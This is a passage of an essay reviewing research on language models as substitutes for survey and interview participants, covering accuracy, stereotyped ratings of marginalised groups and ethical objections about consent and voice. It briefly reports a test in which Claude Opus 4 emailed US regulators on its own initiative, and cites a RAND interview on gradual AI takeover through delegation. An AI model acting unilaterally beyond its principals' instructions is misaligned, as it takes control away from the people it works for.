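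To study stereotypes and the risks of replacing research participants with models, Khan and colleagues asked 193 people and five open models to rate 50 groups that combined several identities. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black women, gay women and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and White, cisgender, heterosexual men more positively. The mean Wasserstein distance between the models' ratings and the people's was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline of about 0.32, which comes from how much people's own ratings vary between traits.

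Khan and colleagues also introduced the Fidelity Parity Ratio, which assesses whether a model is comparably faithful to human answers across subgroups. They judge it against the four-fifths threshold from American employment law, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a warning of possible discrimination. For example, if 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women pass a hiring test, the ratio is 0.7. All five models fell below the threshold for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status. The ratio compares subgroups only with each other, so a model could pass by being equally bad for all of them.

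These results compare how models and people rate transgender women, so the models stand in for the raters. They do not test whether a model's portrait of transgender women matches what transgender women say about themselves. People may also soften their opinions of marginalised groups when they know researchers will read them, which would explain some of the gap. Still, a model that rates a group more harshly than people do is a poor substitute for people in a study of stereotypes and a worrying source for a portrait of that group.

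Disabled people are largely missing from the rest of this evidence. Neither Ratto nor da Silva and colleagues grouped respondents by disability, so their results cannot show whether newer models still describe blind people as badly as the 2023 models did. A portrait of disabled people can also be false because it is too positive. The web page *synthetic respondents*, which summarises research on simulated survey-takers, describes a 2025 study by Kaiser and colleagues in which simulated consumers gave overly positive answers that varied less than those of real consumers. If a simulated wheelchair user were similarly positive, a transport company might conclude that its stations were already good enough.

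### High scores and what they measure

The best-known favourable result comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. They collected two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans about their lives, then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer as that person. The questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. These digital twins matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own when asked again two weeks later.

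The 85 per cent figure compares the twins' accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers. People change their minds, misread questions or choose differently between two options they like equally. If they repeat 80 per cent of their answers two weeks later, a twin that gets 68 per cent right scores 85, because 68 is 85 per cent of 80. The adjustment is fair, since nobody should expect a twin to match people's answers more often than they repeat them. But readers who mistake the adjusted score for the share of correct answers will overestimate the twins' accuracy.

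Park and colleagues also found that accuracy differed less between racial and ideological groups when the model had interviews than when it had only demographic descriptions. *Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026) objects that this result assumes participants from the best-documented populations. Interviews partly address this objection because they give the model the person's own words, so it depends less on what others have written about people like them. But the model learned to interpret those words from text in which some groups appear far more than others.

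The public dataset Twin-2K-500 contains answers from more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions each, which can be used to build a digital twin of each person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that these twins matched 72 per cent of the answers that researchers had held back. That is 88 per cent of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers, which implies that people repeated about 82 per cent of them. The paper also warns that the encouraging results come from a narrow set of known surveys and experiments, which may overlap with the models' training text.

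Results on a wider range of tasks were much weaker. According to *synthetic respondents*, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared twins with people in 19 studies they had registered in advance. Across 164 outcomes, the mean correlation was 0.20, where 1 would mean the twins' answers rose and fell exactly with the people's and 0 would mean no such relation. At that correlation, the twins' answers could explain 4 per cent of the variation between people (0.20 squared). *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) also reports a study in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the individuals they represented.

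High accuracy and a low correlation can occur together. Suppose 90 of 100 people recycle, and a model predicts that all 100 do. The model is right about 90 per cent of them, which might satisfy a company that wants to know whether recycling is common. It would not help a council trying to reach the other ten, because it does not identify them.

Kinzinger (2026) reports the strongest recent results for twins built from survey answers, and they are better on both measures. The study tested twins on held-back answers from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that follows the same households for years. Across several combinations of model and settings, the best accuracy was 78.8 per cent and the best correlation was 0.59, enough to explain about a third of the variation. Letting the models reason before answering raised the correlation without changing the accuracy. The held-back questions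 came from the same survey as the profiles, so the results show that a rich record can help a model predict other answers of the same sort. Predicting answers in a new experiment or on an unfamiliar subject may be much harder.

Simulated shoppers also scored highly in a 2025 consumer study summarised in *synthetic respondents*, reaching 90 per cent of human test-retest reliability in ranking personal care products. Test-retest reliability is how closely people's results agree when they take the same test twice, so human consistency is again the upper limit. The score reflects the order of the products, and the simulated answers varied too little to show how much people liked each one. If real shoppers rated three soaps 2, 3 and 4 out of 5 on average, and simulated shoppers rated them 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, the simulation would help a company choose the most popular soap, but the company would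 badly misjudge how many people disliked the others.

A simulated sample can also give consistent results and still be wrong. *Consistently Wrong*, a research blog post (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), describes a test in which Steffen Jahn and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with three samples of real people and 21 simulated ones from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulated samples could become very good at reproducing their own results without matching people's answers equally well. Human panels have faults too, but a simulation's consistency is not evidence that its results are true.

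### Does a richer profile describe the person?

A digital twin might answer well because the model has captured something about a particular person, or only because it predicts what someone of that age, race and income would usually say. Wang, Shan and Ku designed an experiment to distinguish the two. They took 1,000 people from an older Pew survey about economic inequality and 1,513 Americans from a survey about national identity. For each question, they gave a model eight of a person's other answers, then added a profile of 15 demographic details. They tested eleven open models on both surveys, and three commercial ones, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, on the Pew survey.

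The profile reduced the typical open model's error in predicting individual answers by only 3 per cent in the Pew survey and 1 per cent in the other. It helped more with comparisons between groups. In the Pew survey, the typical model reproduced 41.8 per cent of real group differences with the profile, up from 22.6 per cent without it, but more than half were still missing or reversed.

The researchers then swapped the demographic profiles, so that a model might see a rich woman's answers with a poor man's profile. Differences between groups in the output mostly followed the profile in the prompt. In reality, people with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account than people with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. In the typical model's output, the difference was 51 points when the researchers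 grouped people by the incomes in their assigned profiles, and 2 points when they grouped them by their actual incomes.

This is close to essentialising, because the model relied on the label more than on what the person had said. Checking only for familiar differences between rich and poor would not detect this, since the label alone can produce those differences. An ordinary statistical model also followed the label to some extent, but drew more on the person's own answers.

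Labels worked better for people's circumstances than for their opinions. In the Pew survey, the typical model reproduced 76 per cent of group differences in circumstances such as savings and debts, but only 22 per cent of differences in attitudes. Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to think that reducing inequality should *not* be a priority for the federal government, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government was not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven models made atheists the more likely group to say so. These results fit the idea that income strongly predicts who owns shares, while people with the same religion hold many different views.

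Richer profiles also make people easier to identify. Four demographic details singled out 0.1 per cent of the Pew respondents and the eight earlier answers singled out 18 per cent, but the two combined singled out 90 per cent. People had disclosed their religion and ethnic origin, which data-protection law treats as especially sensitive, yet some of the worst errors concerned these subjects.

### Why some studies find exaggeration and others find the reverse

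Wang, Shan and Ku found that differences between groups in the models' output were typically about a fifth of their real size. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found exaggerated differences instead. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models people's demographic details and asked them questions from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Sonnet's gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically 2.3 times the real gap in the first survey and 2.5 times in the second. Political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67 per cent in a model's answers.

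| Study | What the model received | How it answered | Which differences counted | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Demographic details | One answer, or a probability for each option | The gap between the highest and lowest groups, however small in reality | Exaggerated |
| Wang, Shan and Ku | Demographic details and eight earlier answers | A probability for each option | Only real differences of at least 5 points | Shrunk to about a fifth |
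| da Silva and colleagues | Demographic details | Repeated answers, or a probability for each option | The median distance between all pairs of narrow groups | Usually shrunk, sometimes exaggerated |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the models answer. Suppose 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another support a policy. If a model always gives each group's most common answer, support will be 100 per cent in one group and zero in the other, so a gap of 10 points becomes 100. Now suppose the real figures are 80 and 60 per cent. The same model will show 100 per cent support in both groups, and a gap of 20 points will disappear. Too little variety within groups can exaggerate or erase the difference between them, depending on whether the groups share a majority view. This could explain both faults in Pew's twins, which exaggerated differences on some questions and gave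 nearly universal answers on others.

Chen and colleagues' main prompt encouraged this exaggeration. They told the models to predict, from the demographic profile alone, how "this specific person" would answer, and to return a single choice. Even a perfect forecaster would then give everyone with the same profile the same answer, which would make identity look more decisive than it is. The mistake would be to treat those forecasts as people's actual answers. However, the models also exaggerated when asked for the probability of each option, so the single-choice prompt is unlikely to be the only cause.

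Wang, Shan and Ku averaged the probabilities that a model gave to each option, which stops a narrow majority from turning into a unanimous one. But they started from real differences between groups, so they could find differences that the model failed to reproduce, but not false ones that it produced where people agree. Chen and colleagues looked for false differences and found that in 28 per cent of the World Values Survey comparisons, real groups differed by no more than 10 points while Sonnet's simulated groups differed by at least 25. On whether the government or individuals should provide for people, real answers differed by less than 5 points between education levels, while the model's differed by 74.

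Small samples may have inflated some of the gaps in that study. The researchers simulated about 100 people per question, or about fourteen for each of seven political categories. In samples this small, chance alone produces a gap between the highest and lowest categories, while the real figures came from thousands of people. But chance cannot explain the largest effects. With seven categories and 100 people, chance would make politics appear to explain about 6 per cent of the variation in answers, far below 67 per cent.

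The subject of the question also matters. da Silva and colleagues found that the unmodified models they tested always shrank group differences in happiness and political ideology, and exaggerated differences only in religious attendance and trust. Most groups may share a usual answer about happiness but differ in their usual answer about religious attendance. This would fit the majority-view explanation, although the team did not test it. They also found that the size of the differences between groups depended on how they obtained the answers, and they advise comparing only results obtained in the same way.

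The extra information in a digital twin seems to matter less. When Wang, Shan and Ku removed the eight earlier answers, the typical model reproduced 40 per cent of the real group differences in the Pew survey, almost as many as before. Tuning probably matters too, since Grief-Albert and colleagues had found that tuned models doubled group differences while their base versions shrank them. None of this explains why THESEUS made the parties look more alike on questions where Democrats and Republicans often have opposite majorities. Predicting a nearly even split for everyone would have that effect, but Verasight's results do not establish the cause.

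Whether a study finds exaggeration or shrinkage is therefore weak evidence of which groups a model portrays accurately. A developer could make the differences between groups the right size on average and still assign them to the wrong groups. In da Silva and colleagues' tests, unmodified models exaggerated the differences in nine cases, and only one of those showed even a weak match with the real pattern.

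### Which gaps could better data close?

Models fail to use some of the information already in their prompts. Wang, Shan and Ku compared each language model with a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, that received the same profile and earlier answers. The best language models reproduced about 60 per cent of the real group differences in the Pew survey, while the regression reproduced 82 per cent. But the regression was trained on other people's answers to the same question, which the language models did not have. Researchers can close much of this gap where they already have such answers, and statistical methods can use a small new set to correct a model's output, but both approaches require that some people have been asked the question.

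In Chen and colleagues' study, a simple lookup of what people with similar demographics usually say also did at least as well as the models. It correctly predicted 58.9 per cent of individual answers to the American survey, and no model did better. In the international survey, the lookup got 38.8 per cent right and the best model 27.7 per cent. Like the regression, the lookup needs real answers to the question, so it is an alternative to a language model only when someone has already run a survey.

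Further training on survey data can help only if the data contain the differences that researchers want the model to learn. da Silva and colleagues trained six models on German or Mexican survey results and found that their overall scores did not improve on average. The Mexican training moved the models' average answer closer to the real Mexican average but did not help them represent differences within Mexico, which is unsurprising because the training answers came from national totals. Training a model on the average Mexican answer may even encourage it to give that answer for both a young atheist in Mexico City and an elderly Catholic farmer. Training on the answers of separate subgroups is more promising in principle, but when the team tried it on one small model, the model still failed to capture which groups resembled each other.

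The evidence on larger models is mixed. Wang, Shan and Ku compared small and large versions of five model families, and the larger ones reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the real group differences in the Pew survey. But in Chen and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet exaggerated the influence of demographics more than the smaller Claude Haiku. Anthropic has since released stronger models than either, and these may do better, but size alone is not a reason to assume they will.

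Other faults have little to do with missing data. Reversing the order of a question's answer options changed about 10 per cent of the Claude models' predictions for the American survey, even though the simulated person was the same. Developers might reduce this effect by training models differently, and researchers can at least detect it by asking each question with its options in several orders.

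Better data could improve stand-ins most where a group's circumstances are stable and people have already described them. More writing by blind people would help a model describe using a cane, and surveys of wheelchair users would help it predict which stations they avoid. New or changing circumstances are harder, as THESEUS's errors on newer questions suggest. Interviews like Park and colleagues' can reveal what existing records of a group omit, but they require asking its members. An aid agency could build twins of a refugee camp's residents from two-hour interviews, and those twins might predict many of the residents' later answers. But if a guard started charging for water the week after the interviews ended, the twins would contain no information about it.

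## Would an accurate stand-in still do wrong?

Developers may fix many of the faults in simulated groups. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) presents the main obstacles as five tractable challenges. Suppose developers overcome all five, and a model gives exactly the answer each family in the refugee camp would have given, including the complaint about the guard who charges for water. Any objection based on the model's errors would then fail.

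Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing research participants with AI conflicts with representation, inclusion and understanding, values that underlie research with people, and that greater accuracy cannot remove this conflict. In contrast, they treat invented facts, outdated attitudes, poor coverage of minority opinions and the lack of measures such as reaction time as practical obstacles that better models could overcome.

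### Representation and power

Agnew and colleagues base their idea of representation on the work of the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who held that representing people means serving their interests and responding to what they want. Scientists use the word differently, as in saying that a map represents a coastline. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, treats replacing participants partly as a problem of scientific representation. A model that predicted every answer would represent the camp in the scientific sense, but it would not act for the residents, and they could not dismiss it.

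Accuracy answers much of the objection from representation. Agnew and colleagues object that proposals for substitution include no way to correct a model whose answers drift from people's views, but a perfectly accurate model would not need correcting. Pitkin's definition also requires someone to act in the residents' interest, but the agency's staff could do that using the model's answers. A conscientious official with good predictions might serve the residents better than a careless one who had interviewed them all.

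It does less to answer the objection about inclusion. Agnew and colleagues use "inclusion" to mean a share of power, drawing on Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to the US government on citizen participation. Her 1969 essay *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* called for a "redistribution of power" to people excluded from politics and the economy. Participants in this sense help set the agenda, influence the work as it proceeds, and can seek redress if it harms them.

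Even people in an ordinary study have some power over it. An accurate model could produce the words they would use to exercise that power, but the words would not have the same effect.

| What a participant can do | What an accurate model can produce | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | A prediction that she would refuse | The researcher can rewrite the prompt and try again |
| Withdraw | A prediction that she would want to leave | Nobody has to stop the study or delete anything |
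| Object to how researchers use her answers | A well-argued objection | Nobody will pursue it with the agency or its funders |
| Report abuse | An accusation | No witness can confirm it or press for an investigation |
| Change the question | A reply that disputes the question | Very little, if the researcher reads it |

Agnew and colleagues add that a model will not report unethical conduct to a regulator or a newspaper. This is no longer true of every AI system. In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 emailed US regulators about a case of falsified drug trials invented for the test. But a simulated resident has not suffered or seen anything in the camp, so a regulator who received her message would still have to find someone who had.

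Of a participant's powers, an accurate model comes closest to matching the power to change the question. If the residents would reply that lighting matters more than water, the model would give the same answer. But it could not keep raising the matter after the agency had ignored it.

### The alien in the laboratory

Agnew and colleagues use a story to explain the value of understanding. A researcher studying website designs asks participants to look at two designs and rate their preference from one to seven. An alien appears, nudges the mouse and presses the buttons until the computer has shown both designs and recorded a two. The researcher has to decide whether to count the alien among those who prefer the first design.

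When a person clicks on two, the researcher draws on her own experience of having and expressing preferences. She assumes that in the participant's place she would have meant much the same by the click. Agnew and colleagues borrow the phrase "the possibility of trading places" for this assumption. The researcher cannot make it about the alien, because she doesn't know whether the alien has preferences.

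Agnew and colleagues accept that language models are less foreign than the alien, because models learn from human writing. Models choosing from a list of products, for example, tend to pick the first, and a researcher might cautiously infer that shoppers do too. But Agnew and colleagues think such inferences have narrow limits, which researchers easily forget when the output is fluent.

Perfect accuracy would weaken this objection. If the alien's clicks had matched the next human participant's every day for a year, a company choosing between two designs would be foolish to ignore them. But the company still wouldn't know why people preferred one design. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* distinguishes models that match people's outputs from models that produce them by the same processes, and warns against treating a match as an explanation. A match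 may be enough for the company, but not for a psychologist who wants to know how people choose.

The studies of disability simulations suggest that researchers can also be wrong to think they understand another person's perspective. A blind participant can at least tell a sighted researcher when the researcher has misunderstood.

A failure of understanding does not always wrong the people studied. A psychologist who misreads a model's output has done bad science, but she may not have insulted anyone. The objection from understanding is therefore mainly about what researchers can learn, unlike the objection from inclusion, which concerns what participants lose.

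### Nineteen researchers interview a model

Between March and June 2024, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues asked 19 researchers in the United States to try replacing their own participants with OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo (*'Simulacrum of Stories'*, 2024). All had experience of qualitative research, which studies people's accounts of their lives in depth, and most worked at universities. Each brought an anonymised transcript from a recent study, on subjects such as gig work, care for older people or remote learning. They wrote persona prompts, spent 30 to 45 minutes putting their interview questions to the model, and compared its answers with what people had told them.

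Most of the researchers were sceptical beforehand and surprised by the first answers. Henri (all names are pseudonyms) read complaints about how little control people in care homes have over their routines, and these closely matched what older adults had told him. Nadia found no glaring factual errors. The answers' resemblance to those of real participants made her wonder about her own methods, since she often recruited through social media and so, like the model's developers, relied on people who spend time online.

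Doubts grew as the interviews went on. Cameron simulated a low-income Latina student from Texas who had just been admitted to an Ivy League university, and then an Ivy League student with no stated background. The second student had prepared early, with ample resources and strong family support. Cameron thought the Latina student's answers focused on what her community lacked and overlooked its strengths. Mario complained that he was getting too much detail and no depth.

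A perfectly accurate model would remove about half of the six limits the researchers named. One of the six was that the answers lacked "palpability", the particular people, places and events that make an account feel lived. A driver had told Daria about his car breaking down on a Saturday evening, but Mario compared the model's answers to a study guide. It was also unclear whose view the answers expressed. Elliot studies what workers think of AI in the workplace, and his simulated worker praised benefits that managers believe in but workers don't necessarily see.

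The researchers also feared that simulation would erase what communities actually say. Henri gave the example of an occupational therapist who at first told him the approved answer, that staff try not to separate people with dementia from other residents. On the fourth day, the therapist admitted that staff did separate them during many activities. A perfect model would include the breakdown, keep to the worker's view and eventually reproduce the therapist's admission, if the researcher knew to keep asking.

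Accuracy would not remove the remaining limits, which concern how researchers use a model. One is that a model gives researchers more control. Sophia said, "You get to dictate who you're talking to", which she could never do when recruiting real people. A researcher who dislikes an answer can also adjust the prompt until the answer fits her expectations. A perfect model would make this harder to do for any one person, but she would still choose which people to simulate.

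Simulation also takes away participants' consent and agency. Esme said people contradict her all the time, while the model agreed with everything, like a performer in improvised comedy. Daria had assumed that ride-hailing apps told drivers little, until some drivers said they got all the information they needed about their work history. An accurate model would have corrected her too, so these examples show a flaw in GPT-4-turbo more than in simulation itself.

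Sophia's example is harder to answer. She had asked a gig worker about a practice he clearly knew about, and he was reluctant to discuss it. If she had an accurate digital twin of him, she could get the information from the twin. A more accurate twin would make the wrong worse, because his silence would protect him less.

The last limit is the harm to qualitative research. Several researchers feared that simulation would make it look easy to automate, and said colleagues already considered it less rigorous than quantitative research. Yue, who works with deaf people, worried that communities exploited by earlier researchers would trust researchers even less.

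Kapania and colleagues connect these limits through the "surrogate effect", an idea from Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora's 2019 book *Surrogate Humanity*. Atanasoski and Vora argue that companies present robots and AI as freeing people from degrading work, while hiding the badly paid workers who keep the machines running. Kapania and colleagues see a similar effect when a model stands in for research participants. In their account, the model replaces a community's own voice, yet depends on text that members of such communities wrote and on workers who label data and correct its mistakes.

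The hidden labour is a concern about language models in general, including those people use to draft emails, so it does not show that stand-ins are especially wrong. The use of people's writing raises a more specific problem. Kapania and colleagues imagine workers discussing on Reddit how to resist their employer's demands. A researcher who interviewed a simulated worker might expose those tactics, although the people who wrote about them never agreed to take part in research, and here too a more accurate model would expose more.

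The study is better evidence of what qualitative researchers value than of how often simulated interviews mislead. All the researchers knew they were talking to a model, and many had reason to dislike a machine that might replace their method. A blind comparison, in which researchers had to tell real transcripts from simulated ones, would have tested their first and second impressions more fairly.

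### When prediction becomes cheap

In *The Death of the Legal Subject* (2022), the legal scholar Katrina Geddes examines software that courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. She argues that a defendant's own reasons for staying out of trouble come to matter less than the features he shares with past offenders, and that courts no longer need his input to gain knowledge about him.

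One of her examples is a concert at which 99 per cent of the audience have not paid. You bought a ticket, but a court convicts you because most of the audience didn't. Your decision to pay has made no difference to what happens to you. She also compares two kinds of evidence that an Uber hit a pedestrian, which are the word of a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time and, alone, the fact that Uber runs 80 per cent of the ride-hailing cars in the area. The probabilities are equal, but people regard the witness as a more legitimate basis for holding Uber liable. If market share were enough, smaller companies would have less reason to drive safely, because Uber would pay for their accidents.

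These examples are reasons not to judge people by group statistics. They don't show what would be wrong with a perfect prediction about an individual, because a perfect predictor would know that you had bought a ticket. To object to perfect prediction, critics need a different part of Geddes's argument. Wang and colleagues quote her warning that once prediction is easy, "allowing individuals to retain decisional autonomy will feel increasingly costly". As they describe it, she is concerned about predicting what individuals will do, such as how they will vote. Wang and colleagues extend this concern to replacing research participants with models, and say it would still apply even if developers fixed the faults of current models.

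The warning is that a cheap alternative changes how people see an existing cost. Suppose a consultation in the camp costs $20,000 and takes three weeks. While the agency has no other way to learn what residents want, that is the price of finding out. If a $50 simulation gives the same answer, the consultation seems to waste $19,950, although it costs no more than before. An official who still wants to hold it now has to justify the extra money, and an accountant may not accept giving residents a say as a good enough reason.

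No official has to intend the result. *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, a 2026 interview published by the research organisation RAND, describes how thousands of reasonable decisions to delegate to AI can lead to a situation where "no human is really deciding anything". It suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations. An aid agency could similarly track how often its staff still visit residents before making a decision.

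Geddes's warning is a prediction about attitudes, and it could prove wrong. An agency that saves money by simulating answers to routine questions might spend it on better meetings about difficult ones. But someone would have to protect the meeting budget, since a good simulation removes the main practical reason to hold meetings.

### How much do ordinary surveys give people?

The argument from inclusion can make ordinary research sound more inclusive than it is. Most people who answer a survey cannot change the questions, never see the results and have no influence over what happens next. Arnstein's ladder of participation has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Consultation by attitude survey is on the fourth rung and counts as tokenism unless people have some assurance that it will affect a decision.

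Paid panels give participants little more power. Wang and colleagues paid people online $12 an hour to take part. The participants could decline or leave, but they did not help decide what the study was about. If an accurate model had replaced them, they would have lost some income and a small chance to object, but calling that the loss of a share of power would be an exaggeration.

Some of the powers listed above also exist only to protect people from researchers. A woman who is not in a study loses nothing by being unable to withdraw from it, unless the researchers have built a twin of her or used her writing. But the powers to object, report abuse and change the question can improve her life outside the study. They matter most in interviews, public consultations and projects in which residents help design a service, so people lose much more when a model replaces them there than when it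 replaces them on a panel that rates soap.

A critic could answer that bad surveys don't excuse something worse, and that researchers should give respondents more influence. That may well be right, but the criticism applies to surveys as much as to AI.

Statisticians also routinely estimate the views of people they haven't asked. Suppose a national poll reaches only six people in a small town. Statisticians can use the whole poll to work out how age, education and other traits relate to answers, then apply those relationships to the town's census figures. Few people would say this wrongs the rest of the townspeople as knowers, even though they never had a chance to speak.

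The town's estimate at least rests on real people's recent answers to the same question. Some newer methods that use AI keep this feature. *Validating language models as study participants* describes a technique that adds a model's answers to a human sample to make an estimate more precise, while still estimating the same figure as the human answers alone would. Replacing everyone with a model removes the human answers that serve as a check. If the model is already perfect, however, the check adds no accuracy, and the only loss is people's opportunity to answer.

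Some people don't want that opportunity. Arnstein reported one woman's complaint that nothing ever came of the questions, except that the surveyor earned $3 an hour and her own washing didn't get done. Agnew and colleagues accept that a community may wish to give up its role in research, and say that a fair process would include asking its members whether they do. By that standard, someone has to ask the members at least once, even if they want no further part in the research.

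People might choose their own stand-ins. *The social consequences of AI delegation* raises the possibility that people are beginning to use language models instead of deliberating themselves, although it calls the evidence uneven. If a camp resident let a digital twin answer routine surveys for her, and could cancel this at any time, the twin would not be silencing her. Similarly, Alcoff's partner could speak for her in the delivery room because she had asked him to. If the agency built a twin without telling the resident, it could give identical answers but would still lack her permission.

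### Evidence and voice

An agency can treat a prediction as evidence about the residents or as something the residents have said themselves, and the two uses are easy to confuse. If a reliable model predicts that 70 per cent of households fetch water after dark, the agency has a reason to buy lamps. If it treats a prediction as the residents' own statement, however, it might tell its funders that it has consulted the residents and that they agree to move the tap.

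An accurate stand-in can provide evidence of what people would say, but it doesn't give them a voice, because they haven't said anything. A man may know that his girlfriend would accept if he proposed, but they are not engaged until he asks and she says yes. Similarly, if a model predicted every ballot in an election correctly and the government installed the predicted winner without holding the vote, the right candidate would take office, but nobody would have elected her. Voters would also lose the chance to surprise the government, which is part of what keeps it attentive to them between elections.

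The objection from inclusion therefore applies in full to counting predictions as someone's voice, however accurate they are. The agency that reports a simulated agreement has claimed an authority that only the residents could give it. The residents might well have agreed if the agency had asked them, but they never did agree, and they could later say so.

The objection is much weaker against using predictions as evidence. Buying lamps because of an accurate forecast takes nothing from the residents, and asking 400 families first might waste their evening. Two exceptions follow from the cases above. A prediction can wrong someone if it reveals what she chose to keep to herself, as the gig worker's twin would. If an agency always predicts refugees' views but always asks its donors for theirs, the refugees may be suffering the pre-emptive silencing Fricker describes, even if each forecast is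 harmless.

Official statistics are evidence about people, but they sometimes come close to serving as those people's voice. In the 2000 US census, officials could not find out how many people, if any, lived at some addresses. They filled the gaps by assuming that each address had as many residents as a similar one nearby. This added about 1.2 million people to the count and gave North Carolina a seat in Congress that would otherwise have gone to Utah. Utah sued, and the Supreme Court allowed the method in 2002. The estimate shifted political power between the states, but North Carolina's voters still chose who would fill the seat. Hardly anyone would have accepted officials estimating the votes of the missing households as well.

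Agencies can also shift from one use to the other without noticing. A forecast that one team uses to plan lamp deliveries may appear a year later in another team's report under the heading "What residents told us".

### Accurate until when?

Even a perfect model would be accurate only for a particular time. Agnew and colleagues discuss "value lock-in", in which a model continues to reflect the attitudes in its training text after people's attitudes change. Their example is the shift in social media users' concerns about privacy after March 2018, when newspapers revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. A model trained on earlier text would not have predicted this shift.

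The first silicon samples offer a small test. *How are those AI participants doing anyway* compares estimates of the Republican vote from the model, whose training text ended in 2019, with those from the survey it was imitating.

| Election | Model's estimate | Survey | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 1.3 points |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 4.5 points |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 6.0 points |

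The largest error was for the only election held after the model's training text ended. Three elections are too few to show that this was the reason, especially since the model was also far off for 2016, which its training text covered amply.

Developers now release new models more often, and many models can search the news. This helps most with groups that publish a lot or that journalists follow closely, and less with a camp where opinion changes over a few weeks of conversation at the water tap. Nikita, one of the researchers in Kapania and colleagues' study, asked whether a model's answers reflected an average over many years or a particular moment, and which moment, but users usually have no way to tell.

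A model that learns only from people's past answers may be unable to predict some changes in what they say. Stafford's *Predicting human behaviour* sets out the argument that language models capture patterns in what people have written but not the principles that produced them, so they have no basis for predicting responses to new situations. People often respond to new events much as they responded to old ones, so the argument goes too far. It is more convincing when members of a group come to see their own situation differently, as the women who met with Carmita Wood did in 1975. A model that had predicted each woman's answers perfectly before they met would have been wrong about them afterwards.

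Being asked can cause such a change. Rida, who studies privacy and accessibility technology, found that her participants often recognised their own routines and needs only as the interview went on. If a perfect forecast of their initial answers had replaced the interview, it would have left out these routines and needs, and the participants would not have learned about them.

The agency can find out whether its model is still accurate only by asking residents some of the same questions. If it stopped visiting the camp because the model had always been right, it would not know when the model started to be wrong. And if other agencies stopped visiting too, developers would have few new answers for updating the model.

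## What good could stand-ins do for the people they describe?

An interview also burdens the person who gives it. It takes up her time, it may bring back memories she would rather leave alone, and she may have answered the same questions for last year's researchers. A simulated interview spares her this burden, so the case for AI stand-ins need not rest only on what researchers save.

The sixteen proposals that Agnew and colleagues reviewed gave two reasons for using stand-ins besides speed and cost. Eight mentioned more diverse data, and six mentioned protecting participants from harm. All six also mentioned speed, and none of the three commercial products was among them.

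Speed and low cost mainly serve the researcher. They may help academics who lack a technology company's budget, but a woman in a refugee camp gains only if an agency acts sooner or spends the savings on her. It is harder to say whom diversity serves. All three products offered it, and a customer who can simulate people of any income or ethnicity can fill a dataset with a thousand rows labelled "refugee" without hearing from a single refugee. Those rows help refugees only if they lead to better decisions about them. Protection is the only reason on the list that concerns the participants themselves.

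### Sparing people distress

In one of the six proposals, Aher and colleagues suggest using models to study what to say to a person who is suicidal. Researchers cannot ethically test phrases on people in crisis to see which ones do harm. Another proposal, by Bai and colleagues, would spare workers the "rather unsavory work" of tricking AI systems into producing harmful content. This second case is strong because nobody was asking those workers about their own lives, so they don't lose a chance to be heard when a model does the job.

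The first case is weaker. Agnew and colleagues accept that technical faults in today's models do not undermine the argument from protection, since a researcher may accept some loss of accuracy to keep participants safe. This concedes too much, because if a model reacts to a phrase as no suicidal person would, and a helpline adopts the phrase, callers suffer. The study has then protected its participants by moving the risk onto the people it was supposed to help. A model might still help researchers discard obviously bad wordings before clinicians consider the rest.

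It is also easy to exaggerate how much people mind being asked. *Does It Hurt to Ask?*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Anna Jaffe and colleagues, found that questions about trauma cause some distress, but that participants generally find taking part positive and do not regret it. Refugees who are still in danger may react differently, and a clumsy interviewer can hurt anyone. But a researcher can ask a woman whether she wants to talk about the attack on her village, and if he simulates her instead to spare her feelings, he makes that choice for her. Fricker allows that prejudice can be well meant, and the belief that refugees are too fragile to describe their own lives may be an example.

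### Communities that researchers visit too often

Some communities have good reason to want fewer visits from researchers. In 2013 Mayssoun Sukarieh and Stuart Tannock described the Shatila refugee camp in Beirut, where residents complained of a constant stream of researchers whose work changed little in their lives. A stand-in looks attractive in such a place because the residents want a rest, and because past research gives a model far more material to learn from than it would have for a camp nobody has studied.

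But that material is useful without a simulated resident. A researcher can read the old interviews, or have a language model search them and return passages with names and dates. If a dozen surveys already record that residents want better wiring, simulating another adds nothing. A persona offers more than a search only when the question is new, which is also when the old interviews support its answers least. Relief for Shatila depends mainly on researchers sharing their material and reading what others have collected before they visit.

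### Explaining oppression on demand

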